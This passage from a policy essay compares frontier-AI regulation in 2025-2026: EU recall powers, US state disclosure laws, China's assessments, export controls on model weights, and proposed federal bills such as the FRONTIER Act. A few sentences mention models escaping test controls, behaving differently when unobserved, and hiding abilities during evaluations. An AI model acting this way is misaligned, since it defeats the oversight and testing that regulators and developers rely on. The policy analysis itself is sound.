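| Illinois's SB 315 | Much the same | The state must prove a violation, but developers also need outside audits | Fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations | State courts |
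| China's generative AI measures | A public service that could influence opinion | The company must pass a security assessment | Suspend the service | Administrative review or a lawsuit |
| US export controls | A Commerce Department notice | The company must apply for a licence | Cut off foreign users and staff | Mostly the department itself |

### Europe's power to recall

The developer of a model above the EU's threshold has two weeks to notify the Commission. It may argue that its model is an exception, but it has to supply the evidence. Otherwise it must test the model, reduce any systemic risks, protect the weights from theft and report serious incidents. These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and developers of older ones have until August 2027 to comply.

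The Commission gained the power to enforce the duties on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself and require the developer to add safeguards. It can also restrict a model's sale or order a recall, and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can require new safeguards only if its own evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern". That is close to the standard in *Pfizer*, where the court accepted evidence short of proof but not conjecture. The Act is therefore a moderate form of precaution, because it lets developers launch without permission but lets officials act before a disaster.

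The Commission may still learn about problems too late. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that the reporting duty depends on how the Act defines a serious incident. The definition is based on results, such as a death, serious damage to property or the disruption of critical infrastructure. If a model breaks out of a test and engineers catch it before it does any damage, the developer could argue that there is nothing to report.

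In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the Act's rules for high-risk uses such as hiring software. Negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed on a delay in May 2026, but did not change the timetable for models with systemic risk.

### Disclosure in the American states

In 2024, California's legislature passed a much stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and required them to be able to shut their models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it singled out models by their size and cost, when a smaller model could be just as dangerous, and that it didn't account for where people would use them.

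A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which has no such ban. The law requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The law took effect in January 2026.

The first version of New York's RAISE Act also banned releases that posed an unreasonable risk, but Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 only after lawmakers agreed to bring it close to California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives companies 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois's SB 315 has the same reporting deadline and adds independent audits, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's comparison *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The bill was awaiting the governor's signature in June, and by July a congressional summary listed it among the state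 statutes. In September Newsom signed two more California bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, which set up a framework for auditing AI systems in the state.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the strictest state proposals failed and that modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. Those laws are closest to the freedom-first position, since they allow release by default and rely on publicity, reporting and fines. The fines are small. A $1 million fine is less than two hours' revenue for a company that takes in $5 billion a year, while the EU could fine the same company $150 million.

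SB 53 also provides no emergency response, according to *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. If a developer reported that its model was helping someone build a weapon, California would know about the danger but could not use SB 53 to order the model offline.

### Equal weight in China

China's rules for generative AI, in force since August 2023, commit the state to giving equal weight to development and security, which suggests weighing gains against losses. But a company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before offering the public a service capable of influencing opinion. This puts the burden of proof on the company, as strict precaution would. The rules exempt research and internal use, so a laboratory can develop a model freely until it offers a service to the public.

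Officials can order a company to fix its service, and can suspend the service if the company refuses or the violation is serious. The assessments cover political content as well as safety, and the rules forbid output that undermines the socialist system. The government defines the common good here, and citizens can't safely dispute its definition. A company can ask for an official review or sue, but the Communist Party also oversees the courts, so an appeal offers less protection than it would in Europe.

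### Federal orders without a federal statute

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. President Trump revoked it in January 2025 and told agencies to remove barriers to American leadership in AI. In December 2025 he ordered agencies to challenge state AI laws in court and to attach conditions to some federal funding for states that kept such laws. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so California's SB 53 remained in force.

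In June 2026, after Mythos Preview showed how well AI could find security flaws, Trump signed an order that gave the government a larger role in reviewing new AI models. Developers may submit a model to the National Security Agency, which uses secret tests to decide whether it is a "covered frontier model". They may also give the government up to 30 days of access before a wider release. Both steps are voluntary, and the order explicitly rules out mandatory licensing, according to Mills (2026) in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*.

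Less than two weeks later, the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on Anthropic anyway. Mills describes this as the first use of export controls directly on model weights. The department used an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that a particular export needs permission and takes effect at once, without public consultation. Congress has also exempted most export decisions from the law that normally lets companies challenge an agency in court, although a company can still argue that an order is unconstitutional.

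American policy in 2026 therefore officially put freedom first, but the government held a drastic power in reserve. That power was also poorly targeted, because the department could forbid only foreigners to use a model. An American criminal could have kept using it if Anthropic had not switched it off for everyone.

### Bills that would let officials block a model

Several members of Congress want to write a power to stop models into law. None of the proposals below was in force in December.

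| Proposal | What would trigger it | Burden of proof | Strongest power | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (House) | An imminent catastrophic risk | The commerce secretary | Suspend development, release or internal use | An expedited hearing, then federal court |
| Senate draft | A judgement that an advanced model is unsafe | Possibly the developer, on request | Block a release | Federal court |
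| AI Kill Switch Act (House) | A system that could cause catastrophic harm | Not settled in the announcement | Order emergency action, including a shutdown | Not settled in the announcement |

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have brought most of the state disclosure rules into federal law and added licensed auditors. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that Obernolte introduced a stronger successor, the FRONTIER Act, in July, with Trahan among the cosponsors.

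Under the bill, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the commerce secretary could halt a model for 45 days on a preliminary finding and for another 90 on a full written finding. Renewing the order would require fresh evidence. If the developer objected, the secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing. Violations could cost $10 million a day. The bill would also make this process the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophe, so a future administration could not use an export letter for that purpose.

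The bill defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed verifier to judge whether, with their safeguards in place, a model's expected benefits outweigh that risk. This is an expected-value test. For example, a model that would bring $100 billion of benefits but carried a 1% chance of a $1 trillion disaster would pass, because its expected loss would be $10 billion. A verifier using the worst-case rule would reject it. The summary gives no method for pricing deaths and no rule on whether to count future generations, and those choices could decide the result.

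*Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a gap between the bill's reporting duties and its emergency powers. A developer would have to report a model that escaped its controls even if nobody got hurt, but officials could intervene only when the danger was catastrophic. The post also warns that a company could reduce its reports either by training a model not to escape or by accidentally teaching it to try only when nobody is watching.

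*US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) reports that negotiators have discussed a broader rule, a "duty of care" requiring developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block certain unsafe models, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court. Senators also debated letting the commerce secretary ask for proof that a company was taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). A duty of care comes from negligence law, which Thierer and Howell already rely on, but this version would apply before anyone was harmed, so it would move some of the burden of proof from critics to developers.

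Senator Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Commerce Committee, wants scientists at the national laboratories to test the most powerful models for their ability to help with cyberattacks and biological or nuclear weapons. Her demand is precautionary because the tests would come before any harm. By October Cantwell had her own framework, and Londoño wanted any such law to replace state rules.

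The AI Kill Switch Act would be less demanding in normal times. Developers would have to keep the ability to slow or shut down their models, and the Department of Homeland Security could order them to use it, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026). The bill could appeal to someone who puts freedom first but accepts emergency powers, though it would do nothing about published weights.

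The fiercest dispute is over whether federal law should override state AI laws. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the Great American AI Act the best federal framework yet proposed but thought that, as written, it would do more harm than good because it overrode too much state law. In a September letter to Senate leaders, ARI (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute, asked for binding federal standards that states could exceed. They also insisted that the government, not AI companies, set those standards.

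Committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. On 29 September, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that Senate negotiations on AI safety were at a standstill. The same day, House Speaker Mike Johnson appeared with AI executives at the White House and promised "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). In November, two House committee chairs published plans to keep Chinese open models out of federal work, which would affect who supplies the government but not which models American companies may release. Bills that don't pass before the current Congress ends in early January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce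 them.

### Testing models like aircraft

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposed in June 2026 that the United States regulate frontier models somewhat as it regulates aircraft. Developers would have to submit models above a certain level of computing power to outside testers. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other dangers grow faster. If the results showed an unacceptable risk, the government could block or reverse the release.

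Until then Amodei had supported milder measures, such as disclosure laws and export controls on chips. He argues that a stricter law in 2023 or 2024 would have targeted the wrong things because nobody knew what form the risks would take, and that Mythos Preview changed this by showing that at least one of them was real. He favors precaution for four dangers, but would leave most other uses of AI alone and wants regulators to approve AI-designed medicines faster. He adds that the most powerful systems may eventually need controls more like those on nuclear material.

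Anthropic already does much of the testing that Amodei wants to make compulsory, so a new law would cost it less than it would cost an unprepared rival. But the law would also let the government block Anthropic's own models, which is a real sacrifice for a company that has already had two models taken off the market.

Aviation shows how this approach can work and one way it can fail. An American manufacturer can't sell a new airliner until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies the design, and the FAA can later ground it. But the FAA let Boeing's own employees do much of the checking for the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and the FAA grounded the rest only after China, the European Union and others had done so. Congressional investigators blamed Boeing for concealing problems and the FAA for weak oversight.

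The comparison with aviation is also limited for existential risk, because aviation became safe partly through investigators learning from crashes, and no one would survive an extinction to investigate it.

### The dangers of a power to block

A government could use its power to block a model to punish a company it dislikes. In early 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the armed forces use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. A federal judge in California blocked the label in March, finding that the government had probably retaliated against Anthropic for speaking out. An appeals court in Washington let a related designation stand for the time being. No public evidence shows that the June export order had the same motive, but the letter gave no specifics, so outsiders could not rule it out.

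Congress can make such abuse harder. Amodei wants the power limited to the four dangers, with safeguards against favouritism. The FRONTIER Act would require written reasons, a quick hearing and an expiry date. Setting the same tests and pass mark for every company in advance would also help, because an official who failed one company's model and passed a similar one from another would have to explain the difference.

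Leading firms could also shape the rules to suit themselves, which economists call capture. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) notes that OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal law in June, the same week its chief executive met congressional leaders. Anthropic released a legislative proposal that month and has given $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour AI regulation. Other technology companies and investors have pledged up to $200 million to groups that oppose candidates they consider unfriendly to AI. Successful state laws mirror industry practice, which could be a sign of capture or could mean that lawmakers chose rules companies had shown to be workable.

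Regulatory capture can happen through auditors too. The FRONTIER Act would have the largest developers hire private verifiers, who would risk losing a customer if they were too strict. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* instead suggests that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, decide whether a model is safe to release.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests how to reduce this problem. Esther Duflo and three other economists studied factories that had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. Under the usual system, auditors often reported that a factory was just within the pollution limit when it was over it. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors reported far more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution. An AI audit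 is much harder than measuring pollution, but Congress could copy all three changes. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* would go further and have the government supply the checks until a healthy private market exists.

Secrecy makes both favouritism and capture harder to detect. Officials have a good reason for some secrecy, because explaining how a model helps to build a weapon could help someone build one. But a company can't correct errors in a test it isn't allowed to see. Judges can examine classified evidence in private, and the government can publish a summary that leaves out the dangerous details. The FRONTIER Act would also send every order to Congress.

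### Leaving restraint to companies

If nobody trusts the government with this power, companies will decide for themselves when to stop. Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics at George Washington University, objects to that too. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he accepts that Amodei is sincere but argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company could revise them whenever they got in its way.

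Karpf's best example is the plan to place outside evaluators inside AI companies. Amodei compares them to bank supervisors, but banks admit supervisors because the law requires it. Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. If they earned a fifth as much as the engineers working beside them, many would apply for jobs at the company. He compares the likely result to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed.

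This is a strong objection to voluntary evaluation, but a legal mandate would only partly solve the problem. Government inspectors also earn much less than AI engineers. In 2009 a review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that its own supervisors had become too deferential to the banks they oversaw, despite their legal authority. Karpf is somewhat unfair to say that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself, since the June proposal would give the government a veto.

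The companies' record is mixed. Anthropic's six-week delay in November shows that a company will sometimes give up revenue for safety. But in February it had rewritten its main safety policy and dropped a promise not to train more capable models unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. OpenAI's policy allows it to relax some requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without similar protections. Both companies may have had sensible reasons, but a promise that a company can withdraw under competitive pressure becomes less reliable as competition intensifies.

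Companies that slow down together may break the law. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the Associated Press reported. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. Customers have something to lose, since a slowdown would keep the products they pay for from improving.

The claim looks weak on the public evidence. American courts require evidence of an agreement, and rivals who say similar things have not necessarily made one. Companies may also jointly ask the government for new rules. A private deal to limit the speed of development would be much riskier. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The engineers argued that cheap bids led to unsafe buildings, but the court held that the dangers of competition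 itself are not a legal defence. AI companies that agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would be making a similar argument.

Amodei has asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption for safety talks, while Altman has said that safety work need not wait for one. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, reported in November that most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but would welcome guidance. A statute that set the same limit for every company would avoid the antitrust problem, because they would be obeying a law instead of agreeing on a limit among themselves.

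### Rules that change with the evidence

A law written for today's models will soon be out of date, and Congress can take years to amend it. ARI therefore wants a federal agency to be able to change which models a law covers. The European Commission already has this power. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its thresholds, but its summary mentions no power to lower them. Without that power, officials could not extend the law to cover a dangerous model if engineers learned to build one with a tenth of the computing power.

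*Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) recommends that governments plan from the start to revise their rules for any new technology. It draws on earlier work by Jonathan Wiener, a legal scholar at Duke University, who treats regulation as a technology with side effects. Regulators know little at first, and companies may find ways around a rule, so officials should collect evidence and review the rule on a schedule. For extreme dangers, the paper recommends working through detailed scenarios in advance, because lessons from the event itself would come too late.

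Wiener and the economist Lori Bennear distinguish between reviews in which officials decide what to change and rules that change automatically when a measurement crosses a threshold. AI companies' safety policies work partly like the automatic rules. A company promises to add specific safeguards once tests show that a model has a particular dangerous ability, or can't rule it out. These triggers led several companies to add safeguards against biological weapons in 2025. This shows that companies sometimes keep such promises, but not that the safeguards prevented an attack. A model that hides its abilities during testing would not set off the trigger.

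The best evidence for scheduled reviews comes from air pollution. The US Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency to review its main standards every five years. As studies linked fine particles to more deaths, the agency tightened its limits on them in 2006, 2012 and 2024. It often missed the five-year deadline, and in November 2025, under a new administration, it asked a court to throw out the 2024 limit. Reviews can bring a rule closer to the science, but politicians can still move it further away.

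Sunset clauses, which make a law expire unless legislators renew it, have a mixed record too. The Great American AI Act would have overridden state laws for only three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports. Congress used a sunset clause well in its terrorism-insurance programme. It set an expiry date in 2002 and had renewed the programme four times by 2019, shifting more of the cost to insurers as the market recovered. But a programme to protect dangerous chemical plants from terrorists lapsed in July 2023, though the risk remained, after a single senator blocked an extension that the House had passed by 409 votes to 1.

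Nobody has yet shown that adaptive rules reduce catastrophic risk from AI. Such rules have succeeded mostly with hazards like air pollution, where researchers can count the deaths each year and officials can correct a limit that was too loose. The initial rule matters much more for irreversible decisions, such as publishing a model's weights, because a later review can tighten the rule only for the next model.
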